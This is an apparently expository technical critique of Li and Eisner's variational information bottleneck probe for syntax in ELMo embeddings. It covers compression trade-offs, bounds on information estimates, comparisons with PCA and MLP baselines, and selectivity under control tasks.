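Transitivity is also close to what the probe learns to predict, since a transitive verb has an object link in the tree. The codes retained verb tense and noun number "quite well", as Li and Eisner put it, which is more surprising because no relation label marks either one. Number may help the parser match subjects with verbs, and tense may indicate which auxiliaries to expect.

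### What the codes drop

A parser should treat "player" and "buyer" alike, because they play similar roles in a sentence. A code made for parsing could therefore drop the difference between "play" and "buy". To test this, Li and Eisner trained a small neural network to predict a word's stem from its continuous code. In English, the error rate could be below 15% under light compression. Under stronger compression, at β = 0.01, it was 66% for codes made from ELMo's layer 1 and 89% for codes made from layer 2.

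The network received the mean of each word's code, without the noise. This makes the high error rates more convincing, since a stem that is hard to recover from the mean should be at least as hard to recover from a noisy draw. The low error rates are less convincing, because the parser never receives the mean without noise.

The test supports the claim that moderately and heavily compressed codes lose the identity of the stem, which is narrower than Li and Eisner's conclusion that they lose semantic information. For example, a code could still mark a noun as a person or a thing without containing enough information to identify its stem. The network also correctly identifies about a third of the English stems from layer 1 even after compression. Some of these are probably function words such as "of" and "with", whose identity a parser needs.

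The preprint's appendix has results for the other eight languages. For layer 1, the error rates range from 20.5% in Hindi to 38.8% in Russian at β = 0.0001, and from 66.7% in French to 94.7% in Italian at β = 0.01. For layer 2, however, the table gives 34.9% and 94.3% at those settings for all eight languages. Eight treebanks with different vocabularies are very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point at both settings, so this is almost certainly a copying error. Li and Eisner don't resolve it in the main text of the published conference paper, where they say only that the other languages show the same pattern. The layer-2 figures for those languages are best ignored, but the 89% for English is reported separately in the text.

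The word "moderate" is a further source of confusion, because it refers to two values of β that differ by a factor of ten.

| β | Test | Result | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Stems, eight languages, layer 1 | 20.5% to 38.8% errors | slight |
| 0.001 | Plot of continuous codes, English | clear part-of-speech clusters | moderate |
| 0.001 | Part of speech, 64 tags, nine languages | 71% of information kept | moderate |
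| 0.01 | Part of speech, English | fewest errors | moderate |
| 0.01 | Stems, English | 66% errors (layer 1), 89% (layer 2) | moderate |
| 1 | Plot of continuous codes, English | part-of-speech clusters largely gone | too much |

Both values appear in the published paper as well as the preprint. The preprint's appendix also gives 0.01 for the plot of continuous codes, while the main text gives 0.001. The results are still consistent with compression removing stems before it removes grammar. But the 71% and the stem errors come from different kinds of code at different values of β, so they don't show that any single code keeps grammar while losing stems.

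### Clusters that split as β falls

In the main sweep, Li and Eisner trained a separate probe for each value of β. They also tried deterministic annealing, which gradually lowers β within a single training run and shows the order in which distinctions enter a discrete code.

The procedure starts with one cluster that contains every word token. It splits the cluster into two copies, giving each copy half of every token's probability, plus or minus a tiny amount. It then lowers β and trains until the code settles. If the distinction between the copies doesn't yet improve the objective, training brings their probabilities back together, and the procedure merges them if no token's two probabilities differ by more than 0.01. Otherwise the copies become separate clusters, and the procedure splits each of them in the next round. A distinction that appears early, while β is high, provides more information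 about the parse for each nat of information it keeps about the input than a later one does.

On the English data, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs separated at the top of the hierarchy. Further down, the pronouns split by grammatical role, with "I", "they" and "we" in one cluster, "them", "me" and "him" in another, and "his", "my" and "their" in a third. Question words such as "why" and "who" also had their own cluster. These distinctions make sense for a parser, since "they" is nearly always a subject, "them" usually isn't, and "their" attaches to a noun. "Yourself" and "herself" were in a cluster of reflexives, but "myself" was grouped with "them" and "me". The evidence is a list of examples, without a score for how well the clusters match any grammar.

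### Can a code hold 50 nats about a word?

The trade-off curves have I(X;T) on the horizontal axis, but Li and Eisner plot rates, which can be far above the true information. Their figure of about 50 nats for a word's continuous code must be mostly error, since a word's identity and context together account for at most 16.7 nats even in the largest of the nine treebanks.

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, provide a tighter limit. Suppose a sample has N examples, and let n be the number of the example that produced the code T. The information in the code is then

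I(n;T) = ln N − H(n|T)

and since the entropy H(n|T) can't be negative, I(n;T) can't exceed ln N.

The English treebank has 254,000 tokens, so a code can carry at most ln 254,000 = 12.4 nats about which token it represents, which is enough to identify every token without error. If the 50 nats is an English figure, at least 37.6 nats of it, or three-quarters, must be error in the bound. The same is true of nearly half of the 24.3 nats at β = 0.001. The limit is even lower if the 254,000 tokens include sentences of more than 30 words, which the experiments left out.

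Errors of this size are not unusual. Hoffman and Johnson measured the rate and the information for a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a noisy code and reconstructs the image from that code. They used 60,000 images of handwritten digits, so the information could not exceed 11.0 nats.

| Code dimensions | Rate (nats) | Information (nats) | Error in the bound (nats) |
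|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.20 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

With 2 dimensions the rate nearly equals the information, but with 20 it is almost twice the information. These results are for a fixed standard normal reference distribution r. A learned r, as in the VIB probe, should reduce the error, but the probe's codes also have up to 512 dimensions, which could increase it.

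If the bound is looser for the 256-dimensional code than for the 5-dimensional one, the larger code probably contains less information at the same rate. Either way, 5 numbers per word are enough to parse about as well as 256 at that rate.

Li and Eisner instead attribute the large values to their being "differential mutual information", the version for continuous variables, but this can't be the reason. McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the mutual information between two continuous variables is the highest value one can approach by sorting each of them into bins. It is therefore on the same scale as the discrete kind, and ln N limits it in the same way.

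This explanation may apply to the 400.6 nats that Li and Eisner give for uncompressed embeddings, which they equate with the entropy H(X). Doubling every number in a 1,024-dimensional embedding would add 1,024 × ln 2, or 710 nats, to that entropy without adding any information. The drop from 400.6 to 24.3 nats therefore does not measure how much information the probe removed.

However, the limit of ln N applies to the treebank, not to English as a whole. ELMo could produce far more than 254,000 different vectors over all possible sentences, so a code could contain more than 12.4 nats of information about them. If the rate on the treebank is typical of English, the code could contain up to 50 nats.

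McAllester and Stratos consider any method that calculates a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, assumes nothing about the distribution, and is right at least 99% of the time. They prove that such a method will almost never report more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 254,000 samples this is 29.9 nats, so no such method could confirm that the code had 50 nats of information, even if it did. The theorem assumes independent samples, but the words in a sentence are not independent.

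The proof uses the same fact as the birthday paradox. If the number of equally likely outcomes is much larger than N², a sample of N will probably contain no repeats. Such a sample looks the same whether the number of outcomes is large or infinite, so it can't be used to measure how much information there is beyond that point.

Discrete codes avoid most of this difficulty. With 64 possible tags, a tag can carry at most 4.16 nats on any set of sentences, so the horizontal axis is much easier to trust for the discrete curves than for the continuous ones.

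### When the sentence determines the parse

Varying β might not reveal the trade-off between compression and accuracy, even with exact measurements of information. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) studies the case where Y is a function of X, so each input has exactly one correct answer.

In that case, a code can consist of information about Y and nothing else. The best possible curve rises in a straight line, gaining one nat about Y for each nat about X, until it reaches the entropy H(Y), and then stays flat. Suppose the parse has 10 nats of entropy. A code that keeps half of that information scores 5 − 5β, and a complete copy of the parse scores 10 − 10β. The complete copy is better for every β below 1. Above 1 the empty code is best, and at exactly 1 all the codes on the sloping line tie. Varying β therefore finds only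 the two ends of that line.

Kolchinsky and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits. With β at zero, the network kept about 8 nats of information per image. With a small positive β, it kept only the 2.3 nats needed to name the digit, and at around β = 0.45 it jumped to an empty code. In theory, the jump should happen at β = 1, and they attribute the difference to practical details of the optimization.

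A treebank comes close to this case because it has one tree for each sentence, and few sentences longer than a few words occur twice. "She watched the bird with binoculars" is ambiguous, but if it occurs once in a treebank, it has only one parse there. Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that when Y is slightly unpredictable, every solution stays close to the same corner of the curve. In theory, then, all six values of β from 0.000001 to 0.1 should have given Li and Eisner nearly the same code, a copy of the parse.

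Contrary to the theory, the LAS and the stem errors changed with β over that range, and in the annealing experiment the clusters kept splitting as β fell. The likely reason is that the theory allows the encoder to be any function of the sentence, including a perfect parser. The VIB encoder reads one word's vector at a time, so it can't encode a word's head unless ELMo's vector for that word contains enough information about the head. The encoder has to send clues instead, and the parser combines them. Some clues help the parser more than others, so the gains diminish and the curve bends, and different values of β can then give different points on it.

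The sweep therefore traces a curve, but one specific to this encoder, parser and set of bounds. A more powerful encoder that read the whole sentence could produce a steeper curve from the same embeddings, and might have the problem that Kolchinsky and colleagues describe.

Their remedy is to square the penalty and maximize

I(Y;T) − β I(X;T)²

With the squared penalty, each additional nat about X increases the penalty by about 2β I(X;T), so the increase is larger when the code already contains more information. On the straight part of the curve, the best code contains 1/(2β) nats, which is 1 nat at β = 0.5 and 5 nats at β = 0.1. Each value of β selects a different point on the curve. On the digits, the squared penalty produced ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

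For the VIB probe, the squared penalty would mostly give the same codes as the ordinary penalty, but at different values of β. Ignoring the context penalty, the code with a rate of 24.3 nats would move from β = 0.001 to β = 0.001/(2 × 24.3), or about 0.00002. New codes would appear only where the curve has a straight stretch that the ordinary penalty skips. Li and Eisner tested values of β a factor of ten apart, so it is hard to tell a skipped stretch from an ordinary gap between settings.

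Squaring the penalty doesn't make the codes more meaningful. In one of the three-cluster solutions for the digits, 1 and 7 each had a cluster and the other eight digits shared the third, and other runs grouped the digits differently. Kolchinsky and colleagues also note that if X determines Y, every point on the sloping line has a trivial solution, a code that copies the answer some of the time and is otherwise blank. A code that gave the full tree for half of all sentences and nothing for the rest would be on the best possible curve, though it would contain no useful summary of grammar. A code's position on the curve therefore doesn't show which linguistic distinctions it makes. Identifying those distinctions requires separate tests, like those for transitivity and stems.

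## Does the bottleneck do better than PCA or a small neural network?

If compression removes details that a parser would otherwise memorize, a parser trained on a well-compressed code should handle new sentences better than one trained on the full embedding. Li and Eisner tested this by training the same kind of parser on four versions of each ELMo vector.

| Representation | Numbers per word | Learned from the trees? | Noise and penalty? |
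|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1,024 | no | no |
| PCA | 256 | no | no |
| MLP | 256 | yes | no |
| VIB | 256 | yes | yes |

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and keeps the top 256. It is linear and doesn't use the trees, so it can discard a direction that matters for syntax if the vectors vary little along it. Comparing PCA with the uncompressed vectors shows whether having fewer dimensions helps by itself.

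The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small neural network that learns its 256 outputs together with the parser, so training on the parse trees determines what information it keeps. Its lead over the uncompressed vectors reflects the benefit of this task-trained reduction, but might also reflect the extra layer of computation that the MLP gives the parser.

The VIB probe has the same network as the MLP but adds noise and a compression penalty, the KL term. Li and Eisner describe the MLP as the VIB probe with its variance fixed at zero. The KL term would be infinite at zero variance, so the MLP must omit the penalty as well as the noise, and the comparison measures their combined effect.

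### Results in nine languages

These are the LAS results for ELMo's layer 1, in percent. The last column is based on a paired permutation test at the 5% level, which randomly swaps two parsers' results on individual items and measures how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one.

| Language | Uncompressed | PCA | MLP | VIB | VIB minus uncompressed | VIB minus MLP | VIB significantly better than all three? |
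|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 70.9 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 75.4 | +4.5 | +2.0 | yes |
| French | 78.4 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 82.8 | +4.4 | +1.2 | yes |
| Russian | 78.3 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 | +3.1 | +1.4 | yes |
| Spanish | 80.8 | 80.2 | 83.5 | 83.7 | +2.9 | +0.2 | no |
| Arabic | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 77.9 | +2.8 | +2.0 | yes |
| English | 82.4 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 85.1 | +2.7 | +1.2 | yes |
| Portuguese | 81.3 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 | +2.3 | +1.5 | yes |
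| Italian | 86.3 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | +0.4 | 0.0 | no |
| Hindi | 87.0 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 | no |
| **Average** | **80.1** | **79.1** | **81.6** | **82.6** | **+2.5** | **+1.0** | |

PCA scores about a point below the uncompressed vectors, so reducing the number of dimensions does not help by itself. Training the reduction on the task adds about 1.5 points, and the bottleneck's noise and penalty add about 1.0 more. Together they remove roughly an eighth of the uncompressed parser's errors.

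Li and Eisner write that VIB outperforms all three baselines in 8 of 9 languages, but their table shows it ahead of all three in seven. In Italian it ties with the MLP, and in Hindi it ties with PCA for last place, though the differences in Hindi are not significant. VIB is significantly ahead of all three baselines in six languages, because its lead over the MLP in Spanish is not significant.

The abstract claims, more carefully, that moderate compression gives a more accurate parser in 8 of 9 languages, "unlike simple dimensionality reduction". VIB does score higher than the uncompressed vectors in eight languages, although the difference in Italian is not significant. But the contrast with simpler methods holds only for PCA, because the MLP also beats the uncompressed vectors in all nine languages, by 0.1 to 3.2 points.

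There are two more reasons to be cautious about the one-point lead over the MLP. First, the permutation test doesn't measure how much a parser's score would change if it were retrained, and Li and Eisner report no repeated runs. Second, VIB had an extra setting to tune, β, which Li and Eisner chose separately for each language on development data (sentences used for neither training nor testing), trying eight values. Since training runs vary by chance, the best of several runs tends to beat a single run, and this may account for part of the lead.

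VIB's lead over the MLP also depends on the ELMo layer. With layer-0 vectors, VIB averages 81.8 and the MLP 80.4. With layer-2 vectors, the averages are 80.7 and 80.5, and VIB is behind in Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Italian, by as much as 5.1 points in Italian. VIB is ahead on average only because of Spanish; without it, the MLP leads on layer 2 by 0.9 points. The MLP's Spanish score is 75.5 on layer 2, compared with 83.5 on layer 1. Its score doesn't drop nearly as much in any other language, so a failed training run seems the most likely explanation.

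The evidence that learning from the trees helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that noise helps.

### Learned tags and part-of-speech tags

Li and Eisner also compared two parsers that received only a discrete tag for each word. One used the word's correct UD part-of-speech tag, from a set of at most 17, and the other used the tag that the discrete VIB probe had learned, from a set of 64.

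| LAS | Arabic | Chinese | English | French | Hindi | Italian | Portuguese | Russian | Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD tags | 65.2 | 51.0 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 66.2 | 73.9 | 69.2 |
| Learned tags | 67.2 | 59.1 | 74.2 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 71.0 | 65.1 | 72.5 | 70.3 |
| Difference | +2.0 | +8.1 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −3.3 | −1.1 | −1.4 | +1.1 |

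The learned tags do better in six languages and significantly worse only in Portuguese. Most of the average gain comes from Chinese, and without it the averages are 71.8 and 71.5. The learned tags also kept the least part-of-speech information in Chinese, so UD's tags may be especially poorly suited to parsing Chinese.

Both sets of tags score far below the continuous codes' 82.6, because a tag usually doesn't identify the word. "She watched the bird with binoculars" and "She watched the bird with feathers" have identical part-of-speech tags, so a parser given only those tags must produce the same tree for both sentences.

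The comparison favours the UD tags in one respect. They are the treebank's own annotations, even on the test sentences, whereas a working parser would have to use an automatic tagger that makes mistakes.

The comparison also favours the learned tags by allowing them to contain more information than the UD tags. Li and Eisner say the two sets have the same level of granularity because they chose β to make the conditional entropies H(T|X) and H(A|X) about equal, where T is the learned tag and A the UD tag. But the information in a tag is H(T) − H(T|X), so equal conditional entropies don't guarantee equal information. Suppose two fixed rules assign tags to words, one from a set of 64 and the other from a set of 17. Both conditional entropies are zero, yet the first rule can provide up to 4.16 nats and the second only 2.83. A parser may therefore do better with the learned tags partly because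 they contain more information.

### Why noise might help on new sentences

The simplest explanation for VIB's lead over the MLP is that noise makes individual training words harder to memorize. *VIB is Half Bayes* (Alemi, Morningstar and colleagues, 2020) offers a more theoretical explanation, deriving the VIB loss from Bayesian inference, which averages over many possible settings of a network's weights instead of picking one. Averaging protects against overfitting but takes a lot of computation.

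Bayesian inference works by minimizing an upper bound on the loss on new data, a bound that holds with high probability. A training set is a sample in two senses, since it contains only some of the possible inputs and, for each of them, usually only one of the possible answers. Alemi and colleagues apply the bound to the answers alone. In the notation used here, it is

loss on new answers ≤ loss on observed answers + β KL(p(t|x)‖r(t)) + terms that the encoder can't change

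For the inputs, they average over the training set, as ordinary training does. The result is the VIB loss, which guards against having seen only one answer per input but not against having seen too few inputs. They therefore call it half Bayesian.

One demonstration of the idea uses ten points from a noisy cubic curve. An ordinary network fitted the points too closely and became overconfident, so the true distribution had an average KL divergence of 3,850 bits from its predictions. With many answers for each of the same ten inputs, the divergence fell to 0.1 bits. A fully Bayesian network reached 0.2 bits but took eight times as long as the ordinary one. VIB, with only one answer per input, reached 1.1 bits at its best penalty weight. At weights a factor of ten to either side, it reached 1,130 and 1.4 bits, so the benefit depends heavily on the penalty weight.

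In a second test, on handwritten digits, accuracy was almost the same with VIB (99.4%) as without it (99.2%), but VIB gave the correct answers noticeably higher probability overall. A parser could likewise become less overconfident without a large change in LAS.

This theory gives only limited support to the VIB probe. A sentence nearly determines its tree, so there is little randomness in the answers to guard against. The main risk for a parser is having seen too few sentences, which the bound does not cover. The derivation also requires the decoder and the reference distribution r to be fixed in advance or fitted on separate data, but Li and Eisner train both on the same sentences as the encoder.

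Alemi and colleagues show how to cover the inputs too, by adding a penalty on the encoder's weights. *Fully Bayesian VIB-DeepSSM* (2023) says the result captures uncertainty from limited data as well as the unpredictability of the answers. The penalty can be as simple as weight decay, which discourages large weights. Li and Eisner already used this kind of penalty, but it was part of their general training setup and presumably applied to the MLP too, so it can't explain VIB's lead.

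Experiments on small datasets are more direct evidence. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, added a VIB layer to BERT and trained it together with BERT's weights. They also trained a version with β set to zero, which removes the encoder's incentive to add noise, so the layer becomes an ordinary MLP.

| Task | BERT | With extra layer, β = 0 | With VIB |
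|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC, accuracy) | 87.80 | 88.57 | 89.23 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B, Pearson correlation × 100) | 84.93 | 87.10 | 87.63 |
| Textual entailment (RTE, accuracy) | 67.93 | 69.63 | 70.53 |

As in parsing, the extra layer accounts for most of the gain (54% to 80% here, about 60% in parsing), and the compression penalty accounts for the rest. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned the size of the code for both versions, which makes the comparison fairer than one with a fixed 256 dimensions. In this comparison, the penalty adds 0.5 to 0.9 points. The scores are averages of three runs, and on the entailment task the β = 0 scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the 0.9-point gain there could be due to chance.

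Not all noise has this effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network without regard to the task, lowered BERT's accuracy on the entailment task from 67.93 to 65.80. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues suggest that such noise makes it harder to extract the relevant information from a few examples, whereas VIB learns where to put the noise.

If VIB works by preventing overfitting, it should help most when data are scarce. With 200 training examples, it improved on BERT by 0.7 to 4.1 points across four tasks. With 6,000, the change ranged from −0.5 to +1.1 points. The parsing results show a similar but weaker tendency. VIB's lead over the MLP averages 1.65 points in the four smallest treebanks (Russian, Chinese, English and Arabic) and about 0.5 in the five largest. Nine languages are too few to confirm the tendency, and VIB leads by 1.2 points in French, which has the second-largest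 treebank.

The penalty may also help by removing redundant features. Some datasets for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contain accidental clues in the second sentence that reveal the answer. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues froze the trained encoders and trained a new classifier to predict the answer from the second sentence alone. On the SNLI dataset, its accuracy was 53.7% with ordinary BERT and 36.7% with VIB, which is close to the chance level of 33%. Models trained with VIB on SNLI also did better on 13 of 15 test sets, most of them from other sources, and the average gain over all 15 was 5.5 points.

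However, removing redundancy is a drawback in a probe. If an embedding marks a noun as a subject in two different ways, the code may keep only one of them. So if a feature is missing from the code, that is poor evidence that the embedding lacks it.

### The penalty in a hallucination detector

*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the penalty in a different field, using the VIB loss to detect hallucinations in vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them. A hallucination here is a statement that the image doesn't support, such as mentioning a dog when there is none.

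The probe takes the outputs of every attention head in every layer. An MLP encoder compresses them into a noisy 256-dimensional code, and a linear classifier estimates the probability of a hallucination from this code. The weight β rises gradually during training to a maximum of 0.0003.

To test the KL penalty, they removed it and kept everything else. The table gives average precision on M-HalDetect, a set of image descriptions in which experts have marked the errors. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks hallucinated passages above accurate ones. About a quarter of the passages contain hallucinations, so random ranking would score about 25. RepProbing is an ordinary probing classifier, and DHCP is a detector trained on attention patterns.

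| Detector | LLaVA-v1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| VIB-Probe | 82.35 | 80.79 |
| VIB-Probe without the KL term | 71.91 | 67.34 |
| RepProbing | 69.80 | 71.13 |
| DHCP | 80.20 | 80.40 |

Zhang and colleagues note that without the penalty, the score falls by 10.4 points for LLaVA-v1.5 and 13.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, to roughly the level of the ordinary probe. The penalty moves the detector from well behind DHCP to slightly ahead of it. On POPE, an easier test with yes-or-no questions about objects, removing the penalty lowered the score for Qwen2.5-VL by only 4.3 points.

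Average precision and LAS are different scales, so we can't conclude that the penalty matters ten times as much here as in parsing. A larger effect would make sense, though, because the probe receives about 131,000 numbers at once from LLaVA-v1.5, 128 times as many as an ELMo layer provides for a word, and M-HalDetect has only 12,800 training samples. With so many inputs and so few samples, an encoder without a penalty is much more likely to fit accidental patterns.

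The experiment is good evidence that the penalty can improve predictions on new data when the input is very large. It is only weak evidence about syntax, because the probe learns a yes-or-no label and doesn't have to recover grammatical structure. Zhang and colleagues list syntax among the irrelevant noise that they want the bottleneck to filter out. If it works as they intend, the compressed code should contain less syntax than the input, though they don't test this. The penalty also doesn't always raise scores. In a study of speech models, removing it improved the raw scores slightly but left different kinds of information mixed together.

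### When a simpler method is enough

PCA is the best choice when there are no labelled trees, or when the same compressed vectors have to be used for many tasks. It needs no training on the task and gives the same result every time. It lowers parsing accuracy by about a point on average, but the loss ranges from 0.1 points in English to 3.5 in French, so it is worth checking for each language.

An MLP is usually enough when the goal is an accurate parser with a small input and there are plenty of labelled sentences. On layer 1 it achieves about 60% of VIB's gain over the uncompressed vectors, and on layer 2 it does about as well as VIB. It also has no β to tune.

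VIB's main drawback is the time it takes to tune. A single run takes little compute, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that their VIB layer increased BERT's training time by less than 4%. But trying eight values of β takes eight runs, or about 11 hours for each language with 10,000 training sentences, and varying the size of the code takes more. This is still little compared with fine-tuning a large model, and Li and Eisner recommend VIB as a fast alternative to fine-tuning ELMo. However, they do not compare it with a fine-tuned ELMo, so it is unclear how much accuracy the faster method loses.

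VIB results are also harder to reproduce. Li and Eisner released their code, but the paper doesn't list the value of β chosen for each language. And because their probe draws its codes at random, it can produce different trees for the same sentence on different runs. Using the mean of the code instead, as both Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do, avoids this variation.

The extra work of using a bottleneck is easiest to justify when labelled sentences are scarce, or when the goal is to learn how accuracy changes with the amount of information kept. PCA and an MLP can't control that amount without added noise.

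## Does a high score show that the structure was in the embedding?

A parser that uses VIB codes made from ELMo's layer 1 averages 82.6% LAS across nine languages. Some of the structure behind that score was in the embeddings, and the parser inferred the rest after training on thousands of annotated sentences. It is hard to tell how much came from each, and according to one argument from information theory, trying to separate them is pointless.

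### The sentence already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the data-processing inequality, which says that processing B cannot increase the information it gives about A. A language model computes its embeddings X from the sentence S, so X cannot contain more information about the parse Y than S does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce the same embeddings. If so, some function g turns the embeddings back into the sentence, and applying the inequality twice gives

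I(Y;S) ≥ I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;g(X)) = I(Y;S)

The first and last terms are the same, so every term between them must be equal to them. The embeddings therefore contain exactly as much information about the parse as the sentence does, and we know this before training any probe.

The assumption that embeddings are unique looks safe for most current models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for decoder-only transformers, in which each word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it. These models are such smooth functions of their weights that the weights that would give two different texts the same embedding (a collision) have probability zero, and ordinary training almost surely never reaches them. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. Their proof doesn't cover BERT or ELMo,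 which are not decoder-only, and collisions become possible when a model's numbers are rounded to save memory.

The proof also holds for a transformer with random weights, so its embeddings contain as much information about syntax before training as after it. Mutual information therefore can't show what a model has learned about grammar. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the related point that only one prompt could have produced a given set of hidden states, and that the difficulty is in computing that prompt efficiently.

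Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, to estimate mutual information, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest lower bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and an embedding that encodes the structure.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to people who want to know how much information an embedding contains. Most researchers who prefer simple probes want to know how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a reasonable aim and urge others to define ease of extraction rigorously. Measures such as description length and usable information are attempts to do so.

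### What BERT adds to the word itself

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show why ease of extraction matters. They trained deep MLP probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages and compared it with two representations that ignore context: fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, and a one-hot code, which gives each word an arbitrary identifier. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best.

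The table shows how much uncertainty each representation left about a word's part of speech and its dependency relation, in bits. For the relation, the probe also received the vector of the word's correct head.

| Language | Part of speech: one-hot | Part of speech: fastText | Part of speech: BERT | Relation: fastText | Relation: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
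| Korean | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Tamil | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Turkish | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the 11 languages, but it did better on relations in all 11, with the largest gain (12%) in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

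That conclusion is too strong because the 12% is a share of all the uncertainty about the relation, and knowing the words without their context removes most of that uncertainty. In English, BERT removes 55% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves about relations and 41% of the uncertainty it leaves about parts of speech.

In the other six languages, BERT appears to contain less information about parts of speech than fastText. This is impossible if BERT's vectors identify the word, so the probe must have failed to extract some of the information. A one-hot code identifies the word completely, so it can't contain less information than fastText either, yet in Tamil it left the probe with 1.10 bits more uncertainty. That is twice the largest gain of BERT over fastText anywhere in the study. The probe had only 6,329 Tamil words to train on, so many of the test words were new to it. FastText gives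 similar vectors to words with similar spellings, which let the probe guess the part of speech of a new word, but a new one-hot code gave it no basis for a guess. When training data is limited, a probe's score can depend more on how the information is arranged than on how much there is.

### What the VIB score measures

The noise in a VIB code prevents anyone from turning it back into the sentence, so Pimentel and colleagues' equality doesn't apply to the code. The equality therefore doesn't settle how much information about the parse gets through at a given rate.

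The compression penalty alone doesn't make the result depend on the embeddings. If each embedding identifies its sentence, an encoder of unlimited power could recover the sentence from ELMo's vectors, parse it, and send each word's head and relation. It could do the same with vectors from an untrained network, using the same number of nats. The ideal trade-off curve would then depend only on the language and its annotation. Li and Eisner's curve does depend on ELMo because their encoder is small. It has one hidden layer and learns from one treebank, so it can only pass on information that is fairly easy to extract from ELMo's vectors.

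The decoder is much less limited than the encoder. Li and Eisner's encoder reads one vector at a time, but their parser's BiLSTM reads the codes of the whole sentence, so it can reconstruct context that no single code contains.

ELMo's layer 0 shows how much the parser can do by itself, because layer 0 doesn't use context and so a code made from it contains nothing about the neighbouring words. These are the LAS results from Li and Eisner's appendix.

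| Input to the parser | English | Average of the other eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, layer 0 | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| Uncompressed, layer 1 | 82.4 | 79.8 |
| VIB, layer 0 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| VIB, layer 1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Outside English, contextual vectors add nothing to the uncompressed parser's average and about half a point to VIB's. The English ELMo came from a different source than the other eight, which may be why it helps more. An LAS of 82% is very weak evidence that the embeddings describe a word's syntactic context, because the parser scores almost as high without any context in its input. The small gap also doesn't show that layer 1 lacks this information. The parser may not need it, because its BiLSTM supplies the same thing.

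The score measures how well a strong parser, trained on a treebank, can do with limited information about each word. Differences in score between inputs to the same parser are more informative than the score itself. For example, apart from chance variation between runs, the 2.9-point gap between the two VIB codes in English must come from something that context added to the vectors.

A weaker decoder would make the score easier to attribute to the embeddings. Suppose the parser had no BiLSTM and scored each pair of words from their two codes alone. To attach "binoculars" to "watched" in a sentence with several verbs, it would need codes that contained enough information to identify the right verb. The LAS would probably fall, and a given LAS would require a higher rate, but much more of the contextual information behind the score would have to come from ELMo. The lower bound on I(Y;T) would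 also be looser, which is why Pimentel and colleagues would advise against a weaker decoder.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes of this weaker kind on English. Their bilinear probe scores one word as the head of another by multiplying the two words' vectors with a matrix of learned weights. It found the right head for 89.7% of words with ELMo's layer 1, and for 79.9% with a baseline that runs layer 0 through a BiLSTM with random weights. With an MLP probe, the figures were 92.5% and 86.5%. The stronger probe reduced the trained model's advantage from 9.8 points to 6.0. Hewitt and Liang used a different treebank and didn't require the links to form a tree, so their scores aren't comparable with Li and Eisner's.

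### Control tasks

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it tasks with no linguistic content. In their control task for part-of-speech tagging, each word type receives a random tag and keeps it in every context. "Play" might get tag 17 whether it is a noun or a verb. Grammatical information in the embedding doesn't help, so the probe has to identify the word and memorize its tag.

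For dependency heads, each word type receives one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. If "bird" has the last-word rule, its head in "She watched the bird with binoculars" is "binoculars".

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang report these results for ELMo's layer 1, in percent.

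| Probe | Tags | Control tags | Selectivity | Heads | Control heads | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (tags) or bilinear (heads) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Replacing the linear probe with a one-layer MLP adds 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones. On heads, the same MLP does slightly better at the meaningless task than at the real one. (Hewitt and Liang's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in their table that figure belongs to a version with dropout.)

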